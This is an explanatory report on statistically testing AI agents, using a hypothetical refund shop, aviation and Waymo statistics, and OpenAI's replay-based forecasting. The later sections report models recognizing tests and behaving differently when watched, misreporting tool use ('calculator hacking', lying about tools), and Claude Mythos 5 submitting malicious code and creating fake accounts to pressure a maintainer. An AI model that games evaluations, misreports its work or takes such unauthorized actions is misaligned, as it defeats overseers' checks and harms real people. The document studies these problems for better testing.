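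Testers can also try to learn more from each run by choosing tasks carefully. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared 14 ways of choosing tasks, including random choice, on ten benchmarks. They used published results for 12 to 101 agents per benchmark, so they could test each method without rerunning any agents. They judged the methods by how well the chosen tasks predicted an agent's success rate on the full benchmark and by how many failures those tasks revealed.

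Category partition was the best method overall for predicting the success rate. It sorts tasks into groups by features such as type, source and length, then takes one task from each group in turn. With 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, its median error was 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for random selection. Random selection would need roughly 230 tasks to match that.

The method had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks but did badly on some others. On a set of programming-contest problems, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random choice. One likely reason is that it takes the longest task in each group first, and long problems tend to be harder. It also gives small groups too much weight. It divided SWE-bench Verified into 89 groups, 30 of which contained a single task, so most of a 100-task sample consisted of one task from each group.

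The cost savings in the study come mostly from running fewer tasks. For GPT 5.2 Codex, category partition cut the cost of running SWE-bench Verified from $225 to $47, and its estimate was 0.8 points off the true success rate. But running a random fifth of the benchmark typically costs about the same, at around $45.

A shop that wants a 95% confidence level needs some randomness in its choice of test cases, because the calculation assumes random sampling. It can still group cases by type and sample at random within each group. If partial refunds make up 20% of real cases, it can draw exactly 20% of its test cases from them, which removes the risk of drawing too few by chance.

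The best way to find failures was to start with the tasks that looked hardest. Before any agent attempted the tasks, Asgari and colleagues asked a language model to rate each one from 1 to 4 on five kinds of difficulty, such as how much reasoning it required. On SWE-bench Verified, the 100 tasks with the highest total ratings revealed a median of 53 failures, compared with 27.4 for random choice. Those tasks were unsuitable for estimating the success rate, because the resulting estimate was off by 25.8 points.

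The 100 hardest-looking tasks also cost more to run, at $80 compared with $45 for the random ones, but the cost per failure found was slightly lower, at about $1.51 instead of $1.64. On a related benchmark with several programming languages, the hard tasks produced more failures but cost more per failure than random ones. Having Claude Sonnet 5 rate the 500 tasks added about $8, though a tester can reuse the ratings for every later version. The main benefit is therefore speed, because an engineer who has just changed a prompt can see twice as many failures after the same number of runs.

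The agents in this study failed often, with median failure rates between 27% and 77% on the ten benchmarks. A method that doubles the failures found helps less when serious errors occur once in 1,000 cases, since 100 runs at twice that rate would still find none about 82% of the time. The refund shop could use difficulty ratings during development to find faults to fix, but runs chosen this way can't count toward the 2,995 random cases that support its claim.

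## Failures too rare to find by counting

A zero-failure test can support the shop's limit of 1 serious error in 1,000 cases, but not its separate limit of 1 leak of bank details in 400,000. By the rule of three, testing the leak limit would require about 1.2 million runs without a leak, each on a different case, and the shop takes five years to receive that many cases. At 10 cents a run, the test would cost $120,000. If the automatic grader wrongly flagged 1 run in 200, someone would also have to read 6,000 transcripts.

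A large company could perhaps do that, but no company could do the same for aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is roughly 340,000 years on one copy running day and night, or 340 years on a thousand copies. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the target isn't unreasonably strict. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

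### Shortcuts that don't work

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines possible ways to avoid such long tests. One is to fix each bug as it appears, watch the failure rate fall, and project the trend. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for a life-critical system after 23 fixes. But engineers can't fix a bug until it appears, and for the six programs in the analysis, the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

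Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A team that edits an agent's prompt after every error should expect the same pattern.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini say this happens partly because an input that is difficult for one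 team is often difficult for the others.

A test of reasonable length also can't establish that two systems fail independently. Suppose they would fail together once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent, but they actually do so once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. A shop that uses a second language model to check the first one's refunds has the same problem, since both may misread the same unusual request.

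Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough even for an extremely strict target. They set this case aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. The refund agent is much closer to the exception, because it handles about 28 cases an hour and a sandbox can run hundreds at once. Its tester will run out of money, fresh cases or reliable grading long before running out of time.

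### What to expect after a clean record

Littlewood and Strigini also ask how much confidence a clean record justifies. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior, a set of weights on the possible failure rates, and adjusts it to fit the evidence. After a time t₀ without a failure, the weight on each failure rate λ shrinks by a factor of e^(−λt₀), so high rates lose the most. If the observer began in ignorance, with equal weight on every rate, the chance of a further time t without a failure is

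t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After 1,000 clean hours, there are even odds of another 1,000 and a 9% chance of another 10,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion clean hours must first see a billion clean hours. If the refund agent completes 2,995 clean runs, the same formula gives it a 13% chance of getting through a month of 20,000 cases without a serious error. That low chance is compatible with the shop's claim, which allows 20 errors a month.

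A more optimistic prior would give better odds, but it needs evidence too. Suppose a developer's methods have produced n products, all of which met their reliability target. If we start from ignorance, the chance that the next one will also meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure the resemblance. They accept that a good track record and a long failure-free test together justify more confidence than either alone, but not by the several orders of magnitude that aviation needs.

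The aviation guidance of the time set no numerical failure rate for software and relied on good practice and documentation instead. IEC 61508, a general safety standard, recommends statistical testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognizes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

### 275 million miles

Self-driving cars are a rare case where such a calculation can be compared with what happened later. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Their benchmark, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, was the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. RAND's *With Driverless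 Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that 100 cars driving around the clock would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Both kinds of crash are common enough to count. Human drivers would have had about 58 of the serious ones, and Waymo's cars had about 3.

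These are the company's own calculations, but independent researchers also found a large difference. Safe Home Alabama (2026) summarizes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that the comparison requires a lot of adjustment because driverless-car companies and human drivers follow different reporting rules. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

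The record is much weaker on deaths. Waymo reports no separate result for them because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. Its mileage wasn't free of deaths either:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. A passenger in another vehicle died, and NBC Bay Area reported that nobody was blaming the Waymo. NHTSA (2025), the federal road-safety regulator, lists the Waymo's speed as 0 mph.
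- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist and fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).

A third death occurred after the period the data covers. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas hit a man in August 2026 and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

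Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, below the American average of 1.09. But the 95% upper bound is 2.3, more than twice the average. If an analyst counted only deaths that the driverless car caused, and there were none, the upper bound would be 1.10, still slightly above the average. The average would then also have to exclude deaths in crashes that the human driver didn't cause, and a lower average takes more miles to beat. The average also covers freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets.

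The drop in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, provided that the same kinds of crash cause both, but the count of deaths can't yet confirm that inference.

Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software. The company defends this as normal practice in road-safety research and evaluates each new version separately before release. Combining versions could mislead a shop that replaced its agent's model twice a year, because most of a five-year record would come from models it no longer used.

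### Starting from a stated belief

A tester who can't do enough runs has to add an assumption. One option is to use what the shop already knows, for instance that an earlier version of the agent made very few serious errors. Conservative Bayesian inference does this without asking the tester for a complete prior. She states a single belief, such as being 90% sure that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and the method then assumes the least favorable prior that fits it. In this case, the prior has 90% of its weight at exactly 1 in 10,000 and 10% just above the shop's limit of 1 in 1,000, where a bad agent is hardest to detect. After n clean runs, the tester can be at least this confident that the agent is within the limit:

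(0.9 × 0.9999^n) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

The result reaches 95% after 830 runs, while the zero-failure test needs 2,995. If the tester had been only 50% sure at the start, she would need 3,270. The reduction comes entirely from her initial belief, so the shop should ask what supports it. The 95% also now measures belief about this agent and no longer limits how often bad agents pass.

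The method helps less with very rare failures. A tester who was already 90% sure that leaks happen in at most 1 in 4 million cases would still need about 330,000 clean runs to be 95% sure that they happen in at most 1 in 400,000.

### Testing the risky cases more often

If serious errors are concentrated in a few kinds of case, the tester can run those cases more often than they occur in operation, then weight the results by their actual frequency. Suppose 2% of refund cases are risky, perhaps because the customer has recently changed bank accounts. After 300 clean runs on risky cases, the upper bound on their error rate is 1%. Risky cases can therefore contribute at most 2% × 1%, or 1 error in 5,000 cases overall. A random sample would need about 15,000 runs to include 300 risky cases.

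The other 98% of cases still need their own bound. To keep the total within 1 in 1,000, they may contribute at most 4 errors per 5,000 cases of all kinds, which takes about 3,670 clean runs to show. Each bound has 95% confidence, but the chance that both hold could be as low as about 90%. The shop can do better by combining both sets of runs into one test, which the agent passes only if no run fails. With 300 risky runs, it then needs about 2,935 ordinary ones for 95% confidence in the overall limit. The total of about 3,235 runs is slightly more than the 2,995 in the plain test, but the shop learns much more about the cases that worry it.

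Importance sampling is a more general version of this method. The tester draws risky cases more often and weights each failure by the case's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test. If risky cases make up 2% of real use but half of 1,000 test runs, a failure in one of them has a weight of 2% ÷ 50%, or 0.04, and a failure in an ordinary case has a weight of 98% ÷ 50%, or 1.96. Five failures among the risky cases give an estimated failure rate of 0.2 in 1,000. One more failure, in an ordinary case, would raise the estimate to 2.2 in 1,000.

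Oversampling therefore works well only if the tester knows which cases are risky and how common they are. If a wave of fraud raised the risky share from 2% to 10%, those cases alone could use up the shop's whole limit.

Waymo has used a similar idea to study fatal crashes. Its researchers reconstructed crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the sample contained only crashes involving human drivers, so it couldn't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

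### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A count also ignores near misses. An agent that had a 1 in 50 chance of paying a stranger but didn't counts the same as one that had no chance of doing so. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a bad response to each test query, even when that probability is tiny. They then use the highest probabilities in a small sample of queries to predict the highest in a much larger one.

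If a query has probability p of causing a failure, its score is −ln(−ln p). The highest score in a set of queries tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 10 refund cases has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a serious error, or 10^(−6), and the worst of 1,000 cases has a 1 in 1,000 chance, or 10^(−3). Multiplying the number of cases by 100 has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 cases will have a chance of 10^(−1.5), or about 1 in 30.

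Jones and colleagues could predict harmful behaviors, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, at up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, but the forecast depends on the trend continuing. A fault that appears only when a message contains one particular phrase may produce no near misses. Small probabilities are also harder to calculate for an agent than for a single response. A tester can calculate the probability of a particular text by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token, but an agent can reach a wrong payment by many routes over ten steps. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replay real conversations to forecast how often models will misbehave, but they still consider deliberately difficult tests crucial for the rarest risks.

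### Limiting the harm

The shop can also avoid needing such a reliable agent. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate mechanisms.

For the leak limit, the shop could add a filter that blocks any message containing bank details. If the agent tries to send such a message in at most 1 case in 1,000, and the filter misses at most 1 in 400 of them, customers' details leak in at most 1 case in 400,000. Showing the first rate takes 2,995 clean runs and showing the second takes 1,197, about 4,200 in total instead of 1.2 million.

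As with the shop's block on large refunds, the multiplication is valid only if the filter catches the agent's own leaks as reliably as it catches the tester's examples. A filter that looks for digits would miss every account number the agent wrote in words.

Keeping the bank details away from the agent altogether is safer. The payment system can return money to the original card without showing the agent its number. The shop then has to check the permissions of a fairly simple program. Littlewood and Strigini recommend such separation because small, isolated safety functions are easier to evaluate. A $5,000 limit on daily refunds would cap the loss even if the agent got every case wrong, but some honest customers would have to wait when the limit was reached.

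### Agents that change or recognize a test

The statistical methods above all assume that every run has the same chance of failure, which may not be true of an AI agent. The provider can update the model, and fraudsters can learn what works. Butler and Finelli warn that a failure rate that changes over time needs even more testing, because the tester has to estimate it again for each period. An agent that recognized tests and behaved well only during them would be a worse problem, because it could complete a million sandbox runs without failing and then fail with real customers. Its good record would support a false prior, and its worst test cases would give no warning.

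Counting failures doesn't require the agent itself to be random. Butler and Finelli were writing about ordinary programs, whose failures look random only because their inputs vary unpredictably. A count is valid if the shop tests the same version that it uses, draws the test cases from the same mix as its real work, and gives the agent no way to tell the two apart. The last condition prevents the agent from saving its bad behavior for real customers, whatever its aims.

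This reply is correct, but it relies on a condition that clean runs can't verify, since an agent that recognized the tests would produce clean runs too. Such an agent could also wait for rare, high-value cases, such as refunds above $5,000, and cause large losses while keeping its error rate low. Limits on payments and access are the safeguards that depend least on the agent's motives. The shop should still test them with determined attacks as well as random cases, because a strategic agent would look for gaps.

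## Whether sandbox results hold in real use

More runs give a more precise estimate of how the agent behaves in the sandbox, but they can't reveal a difference between the sandbox and real use. Suppose 5% of the shop's customers attach a photo of a damaged item, and the agent refunds a badly wrong amount in 4 out of 100 of those cases. If the sandbox contains no photos and the agent handles everything else perfectly, it will pass a zero-failure test of either 2,995 or 300,000 runs. The longer test would lower the upper bound on the serious error rate to 1 in 100,000, but in real use the agent would still make about 40 serious errors a month, twice the limit.

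Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty sampling error and the second kind bias. The confidence level in the shop's claim covers only sampling error.

### Where the difference comes from

The test cases may differ from the ones customers bring. Even recent records go out of date quickly. Williams and colleagues measured 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT conversations and found that the rate of a typical kind varied more over time under a single model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation over time may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions.

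Unrealistic tools have a similar effect. A scripted payment system might always respond immediately, while the real one sometimes takes 40 seconds and leaves the agent without confirmation that the payment went through.

Weak graders miss failures that will later cost customers money. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) checked its automatic monitor for cheating against examples that people had found by hand, and still describes the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Graders that read a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

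Finally, the model may recognize the test and behave differently because of it.

These biases can also make the agent look worse than it is. A poor stand-in for a tool can cause failures that the real tool wouldn't, and an overly strict grader can count acceptable behavior as failure. The shop therefore needs to know the rough size and direction of the bias before it can correct for it with a safety margin.

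### The weakest piece of evidence

Singh and colleagues propose a rule for deciding how far a sandbox result supports a claim about real use. The tester lists every kind of evidence without which the argument would collapse. Their framework has fifteen kinds to choose from, including how completely the sandbox records events, how realistic its timing is, and whether anyone has compared its results with reality. Each gets a grade of Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong, and evidence of unknown quality counts as Absent. Then

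strength of the claim = lowest grade among the kinds of evidence it needs

One of their examples is an agent that does well in WebArena, which has imitation websites, and ToolSandbox, which has imitation tools that keep track of what the agent has done. Suppose somebody concludes from this that the agent is safe to use with real accounts. Complete recordings and repeatable tests would earn two Strong grades. If the tests left out hostile instructions and irreversible actions, the evidence on those would be Weak. Evidence that permissions would contain the agent on a real account would be Absent, so support for the whole claim would be Absent too. The tester could still claim that the agent completes tasks with imitation tools.

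Before release, the refund shop might grade its own evidence like this:

| Evidence the claim needs | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enough runs | Strong | 2,995 different cases without a serious error |
| Complete records | Strong | Logs of every tool call, and the database before and after |
| Representative cases | Moderate | Random cases from recent records, but those customers were writing to human staff |
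| Accurate grading | Moderate | The grader caught 90% of the known errors inserted into transcripts |
| Realistic tools | Weak | Nobody has compared the payment stand-in with the provider's system |
| Agreement with real use | Absent | Nobody has compared sandbox results with live ones |

By this rule, the shop has no support yet for a claim about real customers. Another 100,000 runs wouldn't help, because the first row is already Strong. If the shop ran an earlier version of the agent in the sandbox and the results roughly matched that version's live record, the last row might rise to Moderate and the claim to Weak. To raise the claim above Weak, the shop would also have to check the payment stand-in against the provider's system. For now, it can claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000 only for cases handled in the sandbox.

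The rule is deliberately crude, and gives a claim with one weak support the same grade as a claim with five weak ones. A grade isn't a probability, and Singh and colleagues warn that Strong grades throughout don't prove that the evidence is sufficient. The result also depends on what the tester puts on the list. Singh and colleagues forbid dropping an item because its grade is inconvenient, but a reviewer has to check the list as well as the grades to enforce this.

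Simple arithmetic can help the shop decide what belongs on the list. If a missing feature of the sandbox affects 1 case in 100,000, it can add at most 1 serious error per 100,000 cases. That is a hundredth of the shop's limit, so the shop can safely ignore it. Photos come with 5% of cases, so they could add as many as 50 serious errors per 1,000 cases.

A safeguard can change the evidence a claim needs. If the payment software sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order, the claim that strangers never get money depends mainly on this software, and the realism of the test customers matters much less. But if the software and the agent use the same order lookup and it returns another customer's order, the software will approve a refund to that customer's card.

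### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to measure the gap between tests and real use directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, summarizes a method that Williams and colleagues set out in full. It has five steps:

1. Sample real conversations with the current model at random. Remove identifying details and keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages.
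2. Have the new model write the next response, in a setting as close as possible to the real service.
3. Audit the responses automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Count how often each known kind of misbehavior occurs, and use that rate as a forecast for the new model after release.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

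The fifth step matters most for the shop's problem because it checks whether the test itself is reliable. A developer who repeats it over several releases learns how far to trust the next forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, such as inventing tool results and producing forbidden sexual content. For comparison, they used OpenAI's existing tests, which cover nine categories of forbidden content. The tests use difficult prompts taken from real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave.

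Over three releases, the real rates in those nine categories changed 27 times, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 larger changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where they couldn't predict a change because they had produced no violations from any of the models. Across all 27 changes, the simulation was right about 20 and the difficult prompts about 16.

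Forecasting the rate itself was harder. Across the GPT-5 releases, OpenAI's median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but some were much further off. These are five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 responses:

| Behavior | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
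| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents the result as a web search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and the rate tripled when it was expected to fall.

On a combined score for all 20 categories, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 11 categories and less accurate in 9. Many rates hardly changed between the two models, which made that assumption hard to beat. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of those. The simulation is still useful because it can predict that a new model will be worse, which an assumption of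 no change never can, but developers should treat its exact rates with caution.

The evidence that the simulation forecasts rates better than the difficult prompts do is also limited. OpenAI registered its first forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4 came out, and their advantage over the difficult prompts could easily have been chance (p = 0.13). It then improved the simulator and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. These did clearly better, but after the researchers corrected a mistake that had weakened the difficult-prompt estimates, the simulation was closer in 6 of 9 categories and its overall advantage was only just significant (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this result as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

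### Finding the source of a wrong forecast

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model or because the simulator differs from the real service. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference came from the simulator or from chance. The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was software that generated responses differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it.

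Once the shop has an agent in use, it can copy this check by replaying last month's cases in the sandbox with the same version and comparing the results. Serious errors alone are too rare for a precise comparison. Even if 20,000 live cases and 20,000 replays each contained 10 of them, the underlying rates could still differ by a factor of 2.7. It helps to also compare more common events, such as the agent asking for an order number, passing a case to a person or calling the payment tool twice. If the agent passes 6% of live cases to a person but only 2% of the same cases in the sandbox, a few hundred cases are usually enough to detect the difference.

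When the shop replaces customers' names, addresses and account numbers before a replay, it must use the same replacements in the message and the order database. Otherwise, an agent that correctly compares the two will refuse a legitimate refund.

Replays have other limits. OpenAI's main experiment left out conversations with attached files, which refund agents often receive as receipts, and generated only one new response per conversation. OpenAI says that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve its early forecasts, but a refund often takes several messages. If a new agent asks for proof of purchase where the old one didn't, the records can't show how the customer would have answered.

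Forecasts can also be based on somebody else's conversations, but they are less accurate. The researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, though the forecasts still identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. A shop buying its first agent could start with public conversations, but its own customer messages would probably be a better guide.

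### Replaying an agent's work

An agent's tools complicate a replay. When a coding agent edits a file or calls a website, the result depends on the state of that file or website at that moment, and the tester can't let an unreleased model act on live systems to find out. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools and gave it four aids:

- It could see the original session, so a repeated tool call could get the same answer as before, including any temporary failure.
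- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a container where it could run commands.
- It could search a database of past tool calls and the responses to them.
- It could read from network services but not change anything on them.

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. A judge, also a language model, saw the beginning of a session followed by a real and a simulated ending in random order, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

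That result means only that this judge couldn't tell the endings apart. A better judge might, and an agent could behave differently in a simulation even if it looks realistic to an outside reader. In a second, more reassuring comparison, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 and found misbehavior rates close to the real ones. OpenAI describes the differences as just about within the margin of error.

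The refund shop could provide much the same aids: the original case, the order database as it stood that day, past responses from the payment system, and read-only access to the parcel carrier's tracking service. The original case helps less when the new agent takes different steps from the old one. If the old agent never checked a payment's status and the new one does, the simulator must generate a plausible answer from other cases. Read-only access also connects the sandbox to an outside service, so the tester should try to write to that service and confirm that the attempt fails.

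### Failures that a replay will miss

Replaying real conversations finds only what happens often enough to appear in the sample. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1 million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

Testers would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It sampled about 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier models, so behavior that rare would appear about once in each sample.

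The automatic audit needs more examples than that. Williams and colleagues assumed it would notice a new kind of misbehavior that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4. They found none. Under that assumption, and allowing for chance, they could rule out only new kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 conversations. The only new kind they know of from the whole period is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit would have caught it before release, but one fairly common behavior is limited evidence of what the audit can detect.

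The shop has far fewer conversations to replay. A year of records contains 240,000 cases, so an agent that leaked bank details in 1 case in 400,000 would have only a 45% chance of leaking them at least once if all the cases were replayed. Sampling risky cases more often and reweighting them can help, but reweighting old conversations can't reveal a failure that depends on a tool the old agent didn't have.

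### Tests that a model can recognize

Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may change how the model behaves. Researchers measure it in several ways, and their results differ greatly.

Williams and colleagues used three measures on GPT-5.2. First, they showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. Second, they searched the reasoning the model wrote during the run for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Third, they searched the same reasoning for "metagaming", which is any thinking about how the overseers will judge the result.

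| Source of the transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Said it was in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for deception and sabotage | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests that tempt a model to cheat | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench software problems | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

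Across the conventional tests, the model recognized 98.9–100% of transcripts as tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

Replayed conversations got almost the same result as real ones, so the model could learn almost nothing from the label "test" about whether a conversation was a replay, which is what a tester wants. But these figures come from ChatGPT conversations, and an agent's sandbox has many more places where a clue could appear, such as an empty inbox or an order history that starts yesterday.

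More recent models seem to think about tests often. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release testing, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model did not necessarily conclude that it was in one. The figure is also hard to interpret without the matching rate for real work, because a model that suspected a test just as often during real work couldn't use that suspicion to tell the two apart.

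A model can recognize a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier tests by the institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. A grader that only looks for written remarks about being tested would miss most cases in which the model had noticed.

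One way around the problem is to use tools that read a model's internal activity. Anthropic did this, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), and a second model judged whether awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. It judged that this had happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Most companies that rent a model can't read its internal activity. Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab, argues that outside evaluators need such access to counter evaluation awareness, whether or not the model puts it into words.

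### What recognition says about behavior

A model can recognize a test and still do what it would have done otherwise. Cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how far Mythos 5.2 falls short of it. Based on the 43% figure, awareness seems to have affected many choices, but the figure doesn't measure whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

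An agent that recognizes tests could greatly distort sandbox results. Suppose the refund agent makes a serious error in 10 of every 1,000 real cases, ten times the limit, but recognizes 96% of its tests and makes no errors in those. Its sandbox error rate would be 0.4 in 1,000, and it would have a 30% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a serious error. An agent with the same real error rate that behaved the same way in tests would have almost no chance. This is a worst case because it assumes that recognizing a test prevents every error. It probably wouldn't prevent unintentional mistakes. An agent that misreads the refund policy doesn't know it has made an error, so it will usually misread the policy in a test too. Recognition matters more for deliberate choices, such as skipping an identity check to finish sooner.

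At least one model seems to make different choices when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and tested one added line in one artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other work. But a drop as large as Fable 5.2's is hard to explain by chance, and the difference between the two versions suggests that results from an older model may not apply to its successor.

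A model that believes it is being tested can also behave worse, because it may see no reason to be careful if it thinks no real people are involved. Claude Mythos 5 is a case where this is hard to judge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs of UK AISI's July cybersecurity test. In the worst run, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

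The model often wrote that these people were simulated, which might explain its behavior. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation in a simulation. The model again reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the attacks. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behavior in a sandbox as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

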